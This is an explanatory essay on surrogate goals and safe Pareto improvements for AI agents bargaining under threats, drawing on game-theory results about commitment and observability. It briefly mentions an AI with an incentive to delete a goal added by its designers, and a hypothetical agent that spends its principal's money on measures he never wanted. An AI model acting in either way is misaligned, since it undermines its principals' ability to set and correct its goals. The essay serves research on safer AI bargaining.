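# Surrogate goals as bargaining commitments, and their risks when the principal cannot foresee the agent's actions

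## Bargaining through an agent, and the idea of a surrogate goal

People, firms and states often bargain through a lawyer, a diplomat, a union official or, increasingly, a piece of software. The *principal* is the party whose interests are at stake, and the *agent* is the person or AI system that bargains on the principal's behalf. A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that the principal gives the agent so that anyone making threats will target something the principal does not care about. The agent protects this goal from threats as seriously as it would protect the principal's real interests. If somebody carries out a threat against the surrogate goal, the principal loses nothing.

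### A threat worth $100

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explain the idea with an example. (LLMs are large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots.) Bob has handed some of his decisions to an AI agent. Alice wants Bob to leave a local market and says that unless he does, she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Alice is the *threatener* because she threatens harm to get what she demands and would not otherwise want to do that harm. Bob now tells his agent to treat Alice burning $100 as exactly as bad as her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, and Bob's agent will take the threat just as seriously.

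A threat to burn one's own money would normally sway nobody. It works on Bob's agent because Bob has given the agent that instruction and Alice knows this. The threat to advertise is the *default threat*, the one Alice would make if Bob had done nothing unusual. The threat to burn $100 is the *surrogate threat*, which Bob chose so that it would cost Alice the same as advertising.

Suppose that leaving the market costs Bob $300 and earns Alice $300, and that the advertisements, if they run, cost Bob $1,000 in lost trade and bring Alice no customers.

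| Result | Bob, if Alice threatens to advertise | Alice | Bob, if Alice threatens to burn money | Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives in | −$300 | +$300 | −$300 | +$300 |
| The agent refuses and Alice drops the threat | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat | −$1,000 | −$100 | $0 | −$100 |

The two halves of the table differ only in what Bob loses when Alice carries out her threat. The advertisements hurt both of them, while the bonfire hurts only her. Under either threat, Bob loses the market if his agent gives in, and nobody loses anything if Alice backs down. Bob's agent, however, counts the burned $100 as a loss of $1,000. If it didn't, it would ignore the surrogate threat, and Alice would go back to threatening Bob with the advertisements.

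Alice's payoffs are the same under both threats, so she has no reason to object to the change. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this distinguishes a surrogate goal from a commitment never to give in to threats, which protects Bob but leaves Alice worse off. Alice does have to believe that the agent minds the burning as much as the advertising.

### Why anyone carries out a threat

In the bottom row of the table, Alice pays $100 and gets nothing, Bob may lose $1,000, and both would have preferred either of the other results. They would never reach this result if each could foresee what the other would do. The agent would give in if it knew Alice would carry out her threat, and Alice would not make the threat if she knew the agent would refuse.

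Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* classifies the ways rational parties can reach an outcome that all of them like less than some alternative. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) One cause is private information, meaning that each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other has to guess. On the figures above, Alice gains $300 if the agent gives in and loses $100 if it refuses and she follows through. She therefore expects to profit from a threat she means to keep whenever she thinks the chance of surrender is above one in four. Giving in costs the agent $300 for certain and refusing risks $1,000, so refusing has the lower expected cost whenever the agent thinks the chance that Alice will follow through is below three in ten. Alice may reasonably believe that the agent will probably give in while the agent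 reasonably believes that she is probably bluffing, in which case she makes the threat, the agent refuses, and the advertisements run.

Alice has a motive to commit in advance to carrying out her threat, for example by staking her reputation on it, because the agent has little reason to give in to a threat that she would abandon at the first refusal. Once committed, she can't simply save her $100 by backing down when the agent refuses. Such commitments can lead to disaster in a second way, even if neither side is ignorant of the other's strength or resolve. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind the speaker absolutely. A buyer who swears to pay no more than $16,000 for a house wins the bargain, unless the seller has already sworn to take no less than $19,000. Face to face, whoever swears first wins. If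 the two bargain by letter, each oath binds from the moment of signing but reaches the other side only days later. Both may sign before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale, although both would have gained from one.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) gives a version for AI systems. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either can verify the other's action, and the demands then add up to 120%.

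A surrogate goal does not prevent any of this. Alice can misjudge Bob's agent as easily over a threat to burn money as over a threat to advertise, and the two sides can still commit to incompatible positions. Clifton therefore presents surrogate goals as a way to reduce the damage from threats that are carried out, whichever of the two causes led to them.

A surrogate goal also does not reduce what the principal loses by giving in. In one of the test scenarios used by Oesterheld and colleagues, a fraudulent firm called ScamCo wants to sell David, who runs a restaurant, a place in its business directory. In the default version, ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same sum of its own money. In both versions, if David's side gives in, he pays ScamCo for a listing he does not want. Tobias Baumann, who wrote the first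 published account of surrogate goals, conceded in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that a threatener can still extract resources and may become more powerful as a result. He added that a principal can combine a surrogate goal with any other measure against extortion.

The surrogate's value therefore depends on how often threats are carried out. Suppose Alice makes ten such threats. The agent gives in to six, and Alice drops three and carries out one. With advertisements, Bob loses $2,800: $1,800 from the six surrenders and $1,000 from the one campaign. With burning, he loses only the $1,800. Alice ends up $1,700 ahead in either case.

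Bob does not need to know how often each of the three results would have occurred. Whatever those frequencies are, he does at least as well with the surrogate, provided Alice and the agent behave as they would have without it. If he had instead offered Alice a fixed sum to leave him alone, he would have had to estimate how the bargaining would otherwise go to choose a sensible amount.

### The vocabulary of games

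In game theory, a *game* consists of a set of players, a list of actions open to each player, and a *payoff* for each player under every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that player, and it need not be money.

The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses a version in which both players get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. A player who defects therefore gets 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other defects. This means that defecting *strictly dominates* cooperating, which is to say that it does better whatever the others choose.

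A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing only their own action. Mutual defection is one, since a player who switched alone to cooperating would get 1 instead of 2.

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves every player at least as well off as before. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is one, because it raises both players' payoffs from 2 to 3. Oesterheld and Conitzer also count a change that leaves everyone exactly as well off as before, and they call an improvement strict if at least one player gains. Replacing Alice's advertisements with a bonfire is a strict Pareto improvement, since Bob is $1,000 better off and Alice is no worse off.

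In the Prisoner's Dilemma strict dominance settles what a player should do. Many bargaining situations are harder, and Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate the difficulty with two countries that both want a sparsely populated desert where geologists have found oil. Each can send its army to demand the territory, or keep its army at home for defence and let the other country have it. (Staying unarmed is also possible, but arming strictly dominates it.) The payoffs, with the row country's first, are these:

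| | Demand | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does best to refrain if the other is going to demand, so in one equilibrium the first country takes the desert and in another the second does. In a third, each country randomizes, demanding with probability 1/4. This leads to war one time in sixteen and gives each side 0.75 on average, less than the 1 each would get if both refrained. The payoffs favour neither country, and if each acts on the equilibrium it prefers, they fight. Theorists call this the *equilibrium selection problem*. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that no generally accepted procedure solves it, so even brilliant negotiators may fail to settle on the same equilibrium.

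Bob's agent and Alice face the same problem. Suppose Alice either binds herself to a threat or makes none, and the agent, without seeing her choice, adopts a policy of either giving in or refusing. In one equilibrium, Alice binds herself to the threat and the agent gives in. In another, Alice makes no threat and the agent's policy is to refuse. Alice prefers the first and Bob the second. If each side plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, Alice binds herself to the threat and the agent refuses.

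### Where the idea came from

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. The center is a research group concerned with catastrophic conflict between AI systems. Oesterheld worked there at the time, when it was called the Foundational Research Institute. Baumann coined the term in a 2017 post.

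In Baumann's example, someone who wants to be rich, but wants even more to stay alive, is vulnerable to the threat "pay me or I'll kill you". This person therefore adopts an intense aversion to anyone ever creating a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 centimetres. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead. The object is deliberately arbitrary, because such spheres are so rare that the aversion will not interfere with ordinary life. Baumann doubted that humans could change their own values like this and thought AI systems were more realistic users. He also suggested, though he called it debatable, that people's fury at the burning of a flag or a holy book might be something like a surrogate goal for the fortunes of a country or a religion.

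The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky independently arrived at a similar device while addressing a different worry. His *Separation from hyperexistential risk* considers an AI that contains an exact description of everything humans value, and therefore implicitly a description of the worst possible world. A single sign error could make the AI work to produce that world, and an extortionist could threaten to produce it. Yudkowsky considered adding to the AI's goals that the worst possible thing is a piece of paper bearing a particular string of characters. A malfunctioning AI would then fill the universe with harmless paper, and extortionists would threaten to do the same. He rejected this patch because he thought the AI would have an incentive to delete the added goal.

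In 2021 Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer published a formal theory centred on the *safe Pareto improvement*, a broader idea than the surrogate goal. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in the agents' instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off as if each had told its agent to play the real game as well as it could. The field has stayed small. The Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop on the subject in February 2026 and published DiGiovanni's agenda in April, but its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes progress on that agenda as held back by "very limited capacity".

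### What the principal has to know

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider principals who are "unable or unwilling to properly evaluate" the game their agents will play. In their story, the two parliaments hand the desert question to expert commissions because they trust the commissions' judgement more than their own, and the parliaments may have no idea how the experts will decide. A safe Pareto improvement suits such principals because they can use it without predicting what the agents will do.

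Before Bob can write his instruction, he still has to know which threats Alice could make and what each would cost her, and he has to be sure that the surrogate is harmless to him. Suppose Alice owns a share in an advertising firm, so a $100 campaign costs her only $20. Burning $100 is then five times as expensive for her as advertising, so she has good reason to keep threatening to advertise, and Bob's surrogate does not deflect the threat. An agent that deals with Alice every week might well know about the firm when Bob does not.

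Bob also has to know what his own agent might do with the new goal. Suppose the agent could spend $500 in legal fees to obtain a court order forbidding Alice to destroy banknotes. The agent would think this worthwhile, since it would avert what the agent counts as a $1,000 loss. But Bob would have paid $500 to prevent something that would never have hurt him, and Alice would still be free to advertise. To rule this out, he would have had to think of the court order before he wrote the instruction, and he delegated because the agent is better than he is at thinking of such things.

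## When an instruction to an agent counts as a commitment

Bob's instruction deflects Alice's threats only if she believes that the agent will act on it, which she has reason to doubt. Suppose she threatens to burn $100 and the agent is about to give in, which would cost Bob $300. Bob would now like to cancel the surrogate goal, because an agent that didn't mind the burning would refuse and he would lose nothing. If Alice expects him to cancel, she will threaten to advertise instead. Bob therefore needs a *credible commitment*, one that binds his future conduct and that Alice has good reason to believe.

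An instruction to an agent can serve as a commitment if Alice can see it, Bob cannot secretly change it or use payments to get around it, and the agent follows it. Economists have studied these conditions since the 1950s, mostly for firms and their managers.

### Binding oneself through an agent

Schelling explains commitment with the example of a house sale. In one version, the buyer is a company's agent. The board of directors has authorised the agent to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows this and has made no binding promise of his own, he can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The agent is in a strong bargaining position because he has no power to concede. The same is true of a messenger who has travelled too far to receive new orders, or a government negotiating under a law that Congress will not reconvene in time to change.

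An agent may also bind the principal by having interests of its own. In Schelling's example, a private driver who threatens to sue over a car accident may well be bluffing, whereas an insurance company has to protect its reputation for future accidents. A surrogate goal works in this way, since Bob's agent has something to lose from the bonfire and Bob does not. But Schelling's agents make their principals harder to coerce, while Bob's agent takes seriously a threat that Bob himself would dismiss, so Alice has to worry that the agent is secretly harder to coerce than it appears.

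Money can undo many commitments. Schelling imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000 for it. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet. If the third party declines, the seller can sell at $16,000, and the third party collects nothing. Schelling suggested betting with many people at once, so that negotiating with all of them would cost too much. He also imagined firms that specialise in holding such contracts and would lose their business if they ever renegotiated one.

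Bob has an even easier way out. Suppose his agent is a human negotiator with a $200 bonus, which shrinks by $30 if she gives in and by $100 if Alice carries out either threat. Alice threatens to burn her money. Bob quietly tells the negotiator that burned money no longer counts, so she refuses and keeps her whole bonus. Compared with giving in, she is $30 better off and Bob is $270 better off, after paying her the extra $30. Both want to change the contract, and Alice, the only person with a reason to object, doesn't know about it. A software agent has no bonus, but Bob may be able to get the same result by editing it.

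Renegotiation does not always do this damage. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* analyses two competing firms whose owners can revise their managers' contracts, but only until competition starts, when the contracts become common knowledge. These contracts keep their strategic value, and the owners can even use them to reach the highest joint profit. Bob's rewriting is harmful because it happens in secret, after Alice has chosen her threat.

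### What the other side can see

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, studied games in which agents play on behalf of principals and the contracts are common knowledge, so everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. They proved that every Pareto-optimal outcome of the original game can become the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with agents. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if nobody relies on a threat or promise that they would abandon when the time came. Since the theorem covers every Pareto-optimal outcome, it does not determine which one the principals will get.

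Hidden contracts achieve far less. Katz (1991) showed in *Game-Playing Agents* that they cannot serve as commitments if everybody knows that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract solves the usual problems of motivating an agent. Under these conditions, the Nash equilibrium outcomes are the same with agents as without them. Alice can't react to an instruction she can't see, so whatever she does, Bob's best hidden instruction makes the agent act as Bob would have acted himself. In this case, that means ignoring the bonfire.

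Katz added that these conditions usually fail in practice. Clauses that a principal writes only to motivate the agent or share risk with it may then also commit the agent. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, found another exception, which applies when outsiders can see that a principal has hired an agent but cannot read the contract. In their example, one player offers another either $1 or $5 out of $6, and both get nothing if the second player rejects the offer. The second player would accept $1 if she played for herself, so the first player offers $1. If she hires an agent instead, she can use a "tough" contract, which pays only for rejecting the low offer or accepting the high one, or a "weak" contract, which pays for accepting either offer.

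If the first player can read a tough contract, he offers $5. If he can't read it, he will still offer $1 as long as he thinks the chance of a weak contract is at least one in five. But Koçkesen and Ok argue that this belief makes little sense, because the second player wouldn't pay an agent to accept an offer she would have accepted herself for free. The first player should therefore conclude that the contract is tough and offer $5. The argument requires that hiring is cheap enough, that only one side can hire, and that nobody renegotiates the contract once bargaining begins.

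This exception does not cover a hidden surrogate goal. Koçkesen and Ok's result concerns outcomes that are already Nash equilibria of the game without agents, such as the $5 offer. Giving in to Alice's threat to burn her own money is not one of these, because Bob would always do better to let her burn it. If Alice sees only that Bob has hired an agent, she has more reason to suspect that it has orders to refuse everything than that it has a surrogate goal.

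Suppose instead that Alice can inspect the agent, but that her inspection is occasionally wrong. According to Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, even a slight amount of noise in observing the first mover's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, explain why and report an experiment. In their game a leader chooses S or C, and a follower then receives a signal of that choice and replies with S or C. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

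| | Follower replies S | Follower replies C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader chooses S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader chooses C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower does best to match the leader. With a perfect signal, the leader chooses S, the follower matches it, and the leader earns 4.80. If the signal is wrong one time in a hundred, a follower who is certain that the leader has chosen S will treat a signal of C as an error and still reply S. But then the leader can earn 6.40 by choosing C instead, so the follower would be wrong to be certain of S. In the only equilibrium without randomizing, both players choose C and the follower ignores the signal.

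Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomize. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) showed that the noisy game also has a randomized equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small. Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on students, with 20 leaders and 20 followers at each level of noise. When 1% of signals were wrong, the number of leaders choosing S rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the fifth. When 10% were wrong, it rose from 7 to 14. The leaders therefore kept most of their advantage. However, *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?* (Schlag and Oechssler, 2001) modelled players who learn or evolve in various ways and found that these processes often favour Bagwell's outcome.

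The same is true for Bob. If Alice is so sure he included the surrogate goal that she would dismiss a bad inspection result as a fluke, Bob gains by leaving the goal out. So she has to be willing to return to the default threat after a bad result, even though some bad results will be false alarms.

### One-sided and mutual instructions

Bob's surrogate goal is *unilateral* because it changes only his own agent's goals. Alice pursues her interests as before, and she doesn't need an agent, since she can read Bob's instruction and act for herself. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this kind of change particularly interesting because only one party needs to be able to delegate credibly.

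The two countries that want the same desert need a *mutual* instruction. Each parliament tells its commission to send only the country's leader, without an army, and to treat a clash between the leaders as being as bad as war. The commissions then have as much reason to avoid a clash as they had to avoid a war, but a clash does the countries no harm. Each instruction has to depend on the other, because if one country leaves its army at home unconditionally and the other sends troops, the armed country gets 5 and the unarmed one gets −5.

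Without such a link, restricting one's own agent achieves less. In *Bilateral Commitment*, Bade, Haeringer and Renou study two players who can each rule out some of their own actions but cannot sign a binding agreement. This lets them reach a wide range of outcomes, but in nearly all games those outcomes are inefficient, meaning that another outcome would be better for both. Committing step by step does not change which outcomes they can reach.

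Instructions that depend on each other can easily become circular. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, gives the example of two shops that each advertise a television for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. The paper avoids this problem by letting each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on its final action.

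Their example is a divorce in which each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is otherwise aggressive. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs given earlier, each spouse gets 3 if both hire flexible lawyers. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer gets only 2, because the other spouse's flexible lawyer is then aggressive too. This works only if the lawyers know each other's type.

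Kalai and colleagues then proved that, in any finite two-player game, suitable commitments of this kind can sustain every feasible pair of average payoffs in which each player gets at least what they could secure against a hostile opponent. Each player remains free to play the original game without committing to anything.

### Program games and Theorem 1

A *program game* is a precise version of the same idea. Each player submits a computer program that reads the other players' programs and then outputs an action in the original game. A Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs is a *program equilibrium*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". If either player submits a different program, the other's program defects, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium.

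Oesterheld and Conitzer add a command that tells a skilled agent to play a specified game as well as it can. The principal does not have to specify, or even understand, how the agent chooses. Each parliament in the desert dispute can then give an instruction to play the surrogate game if the other parliament's instruction is analogous, and otherwise to make the military demand. The surrogate game is the contest between leaders without armies, with the commissions' altered view of a clash.

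Their Theorem 1 says that for any safe Pareto improvement there is a program equilibrium in which the agents play it, provided that the default instruction gives each player at least that player's *threat point*. The threat point is the lowest payoff that the other players can force on someone who responds as well as possible. For player 1 in a two-player game it is

v₁ = min over σ₂ of max over σ₁ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂),

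where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two players' strategies, which may be random, and u₁ is player 1's average payoff. Player 2 picks the strategy that hurts player 1 most, knowing that player 1 will make the best of it.

For the proof, Oesterheld and Conitzer have every player submit the same program. It first compares the other programs with its own text. If one differs, it plays the strategy that holds the player who submitted it down to the threat point. If they all match, it tells the agent to play the improved game. Consider a player who is thinking of submitting something else. That player's average payoffs line up as follows:

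payoff from deviating ≤ threat point ≤ payoff under the default instruction ≤ payoff under the safe Pareto improvement.

The first inequality holds because the other programs punish the deviation. The second is the theorem's condition, and the last makes the change a safe Pareto improvement. Together, they imply that no player gains by deviating.

In the desert dispute the threat point is 0, because if one country sends its army to demand the desert, the other's best response is to keep its own army at home for defence, which gives it 0. This is why the instruction falls back on the military demand. The randomized equilibrium described earlier gives each country 0.75 on average, so it meets the theorem's condition. But if the commissions would go to war one time in three, and otherwise each country would get the desert equally often, the default would be worth −1/3 to each country and the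 condition would fail.

This condition is awkward because it concerns the agents' default play, which the principals are assumed to be unable to predict. The problem does not arise in the desert dispute because every possible result of the surrogate game gives each country at least 0. Neither country can gain by deviating, however badly the commissions would have handled the original game. If some results of the improved version of a game were still below the threat point, the principals would have to estimate how often those results would occur.

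The program in the proof treats another program as "analogous" only if its text is identical. Under this test, if the two parliaments wrote the same idea in different words, each commission could conclude that the other's instruction doesn't match. Both would then make the military demand, and the countries would go to war. A looser test, such as "do your part if the other program would do its part", can leave each program waiting for the result of simulating the other. Researchers have found several ways around this, but Oesterheld and Conitzer chose the identical text because it is the simplest. They also mention a contract that takes effect only when everyone has signed it. If the parliaments couldn't agree on its wording, they would merely be left with the default instruction.

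Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the theorem as mostly an application of existing ideas. Kalai and colleagues proved that conditional commitments can enforce almost any reasonable outcome, so enforceability is not unique to safe Pareto improvements. The advantage of a safe Pareto improvement is that the principals can agree to it without first working out what the default is worth to them.

### Refusing threats instead

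If Bob can make a binding commitment, he might simply commit his agent never to give in. This would leave Alice worse off, as Oesterheld and colleagues note, but Bob may not care. If Alice learns of the policy and believes it before she decides, she has no reason to threaten him, and he keeps his market and his reputation.

He can let the agent give in occasionally and still make threats unprofitable. On the figures used earlier, Alice profits from a threat only if the agent gives in more than one time in four. If the agent gives in at random one time in five, Alice loses $20 on average by threatening. The same method works for unfair offers. Suppose that an equal split of $100 is fair and the other side demands $60. If the agent accepts at random slightly less than five times in six, the other side gets slightly less than $50 on average. It therefore gains nothing by demanding more than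 its fair share, and the two still make a deal most of the time.

Defenders of *logical decision theories* favour policies of this kind. Under these theories, an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure wherever that output matters, including in other people's predictions of what it will do. If Alice threatens only those she expects to surrender, such an agent can avoid threats by being someone it is unprofitable to threaten. On this view, a threatener who commits first is not a serious problem, because committing to threaten somebody with such a policy would be irrational.

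DiGiovanni replies that although threatening Bob is irrational for someone who knows his policy, Alice may have committed herself earlier, when she expected him to have a different one. DiGiovanni also considers it debatable whether functional decision theory, one of the logical decision theories, forbids giving in to threats as the theory is usually defined.

The reply matters because refusing is expensive when it fails to deter Alice. If she has already bound herself to advertise if refused, an agent that never gives in costs Bob $1,000, and one that gives in one time in five costs him $860 on average. If she has bound herself to burn money instead, the first agent costs him nothing and the second costs him $60 on average. Bob can therefore have his agent refuse most threats and also give it a surrogate goal, which limits his losses when Alice misjudges how likely the agent is to refuse.

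A surrogate goal can also come too late to deflect Alice, if she committed to advertising before she heard of the surrogate. The Center on Long-Term Risk says in its research agenda that surrogate goals arguably work only if principals adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. But Alice needs less foresight with a surrogate goal than with a policy of refusal. She has to know that the agent treats the two threats alike, and she can still be quite wrong about how often it gives in.

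Refusing unfair demands also requires some idea of what is fair. If one side thinks it deserves $60 and the other thinks an equal split is fair, each will think the other is trying to exploit it, and some deals will fail even though both are acting in good faith. The center considers it an advantage of safe Pareto improvements that the parties can benefit without agreeing on a fair division.

### The advantage of moving first

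Oesterheld and Conitzer raise a related objection to unilateral improvements. If only one party can commit, it could choose the commitment it likes best and let the other respond, even if the other ends up worse off.

For example, two players each send a robot to work on one of two projects. The second robot manages a resource that both need, and the first can use it honestly or steal from it. By default, the first robot steals and the second guards the resource tightly, which wastes effort. The players get payoffs of 2 and 4 if both robots work on Project 1, 4 and 2 if both work on Project 2, and 1 each if the robots choose different projects.

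The first player can improve on this by forbidding its robot to steal and telling it to value each result without theft as it would have valued the corresponding result with theft. The second robot then has no reason to guard the resource, and the robots still compete over the projects as before. The players get 3 and 5 on Project 1, or 5 and 3 on Project 2, and they also do better than before if the robots choose different projects.

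The first player could instead commit their robot to honest work on Project 2. The second robot's best response is to join it, so the first player gets 5 for certain. The second player gets 3, but might have got 4 by default.

Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this objection holds in many situations, but give two reasons why it does not always hold. First, a sense of fairness or a desire for revenge can be enough to commit people against "commitment trickery" that clearly leaves them worse off, even if they cannot write detailed instructions for an agent. In the example, an offended second player might have the robot guard the resource anyway, which would leave both players with nothing. Second, a player who expects to meet many such manoeuvres may want to become known for resisting coercion, whereas going along with a unilateral safe Pareto improvement does that player no harm and would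 probably help its reputation.

Whether either reason applies to Bob depends on Alice. If she is vengeful, or if other firms are watching, she may run the advertisements to punish a pledge of refusal, while a surrogate goal gives her nothing to punish. If she is a calculating stranger who will never deal with him again, Bob does better with the pledge, as long as she reads it in time. In the earlier example of ten threats, he still lost $1,800 with a surrogate goal because the agent gave in to six of them. A pledge that stopped Alice from making the threats would have prevented that loss.

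Bob may not know whether he is moving first. Van Damme and Hurkens (1993), in *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing*, analysed games in which each player can either commit early or wait and respond to the other's move. They asked whether a player who would gain by moving first might wait for fear that both will commit at once. They found that every equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomizes can still occur, including those in which a player would have gained by moving first. If Bob pledges to refuse on the same day that Alice commits to advertising, the campaign goes ahead and he loses $1,000. If he had published a credible surrogate goal the week before, she could have committed to burning the money instead.

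## Choosing the surrogate goal and how much weight to give it

Before Bob publishes a surrogate goal, he has to decide what the agent should mind and how strongly. Baumann proposed requirements for this choice, though he found the details "surprisingly difficult" to specify.

### Keeping the goal out of ordinary business

An agent may act on a surrogate goal even when nobody is threatening anyone. If Bob simply told his agent to prevent the burning of money, it might spend his money campaigning against artists who burn banknotes to protest against capitalism. Oesterheld and colleagues mention this danger and tested their own agents for similar behaviour.

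Baumann's simplest remedy is to choose a surrogate goal about something rare, such as his platinum sphere. Adding a temperature and an irregular shape to the description would make an accidental encounter even less likely. Even then, the agent might spend money on precautions, such as keeping platinum away from likely extortionists, just as Bob's agent might pay $500 for a court order against destroying banknotes.

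Baumann considers a *dormant* goal more elegant. It becomes active only when somebody makes a threat, so the agent objects to a sphere that someone makes to carry out a threat and is indifferent to all others. This goal gives Bob's agent no reason to buy the court order before Alice approaches, although the agent may still buy it afterwards.

A dormant goal also lets Bob choose something he would like to happen. His agent could treat a $100 donation by Alice to the local hospital as a $1,000 loss, but only if she donates to carry out a threat. (An agent with a permanent aversion to donations would obstruct the hospital's fundraising.) If this variant worked, Alice would do some good whenever she carried out a threat, but Baumann thought it particularly brittle.

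The agent now has to recognise threats. If it overlooks a threat to burn money, Alice will go back to advertising. It may also see a threat where there is none and pay needlessly. Suppose a wholesaler offers Bob's agent some surplus stock for $300 and mentions that she will otherwise burn it, at a loss to her of $100. An agent that mistook this for a surrogate threat would buy goods that Bob has no use for.

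The blog post *extortion and trade negotiations* lists conditions for extortion, and Alice's threat to advertise meets them all. She likes Bob's surrender best, while he would rather she had left him alone. Carrying out the threat is worse for her than dropping it or never making it. It is also worse for Bob than being left alone. This last condition separates extortion from hard bargaining, in which each side threatens only to walk away.

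A surrogate threat fails the last condition by design, since the bonfire does Bob no harm. To recognise one, his agent therefore has to work out what the other person would do if she had nothing to demand, rather than look for harm to Bob. Alice would keep her $100, whereas the wholesaler would burn her unsold stock anyway.

People often disagree about what would have happened otherwise. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests taking as the default whatever a person would do to maximise their own utility, but concedes that this is vague. A photographer who accidentally catches an adulterous couple in the background of a picture and charges them a reasonable fee to suppress it may be doing them a favour, but one who deliberately waits where such couples meet looks more like a blackmailer. Bob's agent could face a similar problem if an artist who was going to burn $100 in a performance anyway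 demanded $300 to call it off. If the agent believes that the artist would burn the money only as a threat, the artist has a threat that costs him nothing extra to carry out.

### Separate targets and a matching scale

Baumann also wants the surrogate to be independent of the original goal, so that no single act harms both. Someone afraid of being killed gains nothing from adopting the surrogate goal of preventing murder, because a death threat targets both goals. Bob would make the same mistake if he told his agent to mind Alice wasting money on leaflets, since she could threaten to print leaflets attacking his shop.

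Even if the goals are independent, Alice can threaten to burn $100 and spend another $100 on advertisements. Baumann points out that making the agent care more about the surrogate does not rule this out, because she may want to make the largest threat she can. An all-or-nothing surrogate encourages her to combine the two threats. If the agent counts any bonfire as a $1,000 loss, Alice needs to burn only one dollar, and since burning more would not increase the loss, she has to add the advertisements to make a larger threat. Baumann therefore suggests a surrogate with no upper limit, such as a sphere that the agent hates more the bigger it is.

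Bob's rule for weighing burned money has to fit threats of every size. Since $100 of advertising does him $1,000 of damage, he would naturally count each burned dollar as a $10 loss. But suppose a $1,000 campaign would ruin him and cost him $50,000, while $1,000 of burned money counts as only $10,000. Alice will then back small demands by threatening to burn money and large ones by threatening to advertise, so Bob will have no protection against the threats that could ruin him.

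### Neither more nor less attractive to threaten

Baumann calls a surrogate goal *threatener-friendly* if it makes threats more attractive, *threatener-hostile* if it makes them less attractive, and *threatener-neutral* if it does neither. He recommends staying as close to neutral as possible. A friendly surrogate goal helps extortionists gain resources. For instance, people who would not risk prison by threatening murder might be willing to make a threat involving a sphere of platinum. A hostile one gives threateners a reason to punish Bob for adopting it. They would target his real interests, because those are all he cares about when he decides whether to adopt the goal. Baumann suggests adopting a surrogate goal before taking any hostile measure, such as pledging never to give in, so that any punishment for the pledge is directed at the surrogate goal instead of Bob's real interests.

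Bob can roughly check neutrality with three ratios from *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. As a rule of thumb, extortion works well only if the first and third are above 1 and the second is below 1. For the bonfire, Bob counts his loss as $1,000, the value his agent assigns to it.

| | Advertising, if it costs Alice $100 | Advertising, if it costs her $20 | Burning $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
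| Alice's gain if the agent gives in ÷ her cost of carrying out the threat | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| Bob's loss from giving in ÷ his further loss if she carries out the threat | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Bob's loss if she carries out the threat ÷ her cost | 10 | 50 | 10 |

Burning is equal to the $100 campaign in every row. In the middle column, Alice owns a share in an advertising firm and has no reason to switch to burning.

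Costs also change over time. Baumann notes that better mining technology could make platinum spheres easy to produce, or other industries might use up all the platinum. He would like a surrogate whose cost rises and falls with that of the original threat, or a "surrogate goal function" that picks a suitable surrogate for any circumstances. Bob might tell his agent to treat the burning of a sum of money as being as bad as the campaign Alice could buy with that sum at the time. This valuation would keep up with advertising prices, but the agent would have to know what Alice pays.

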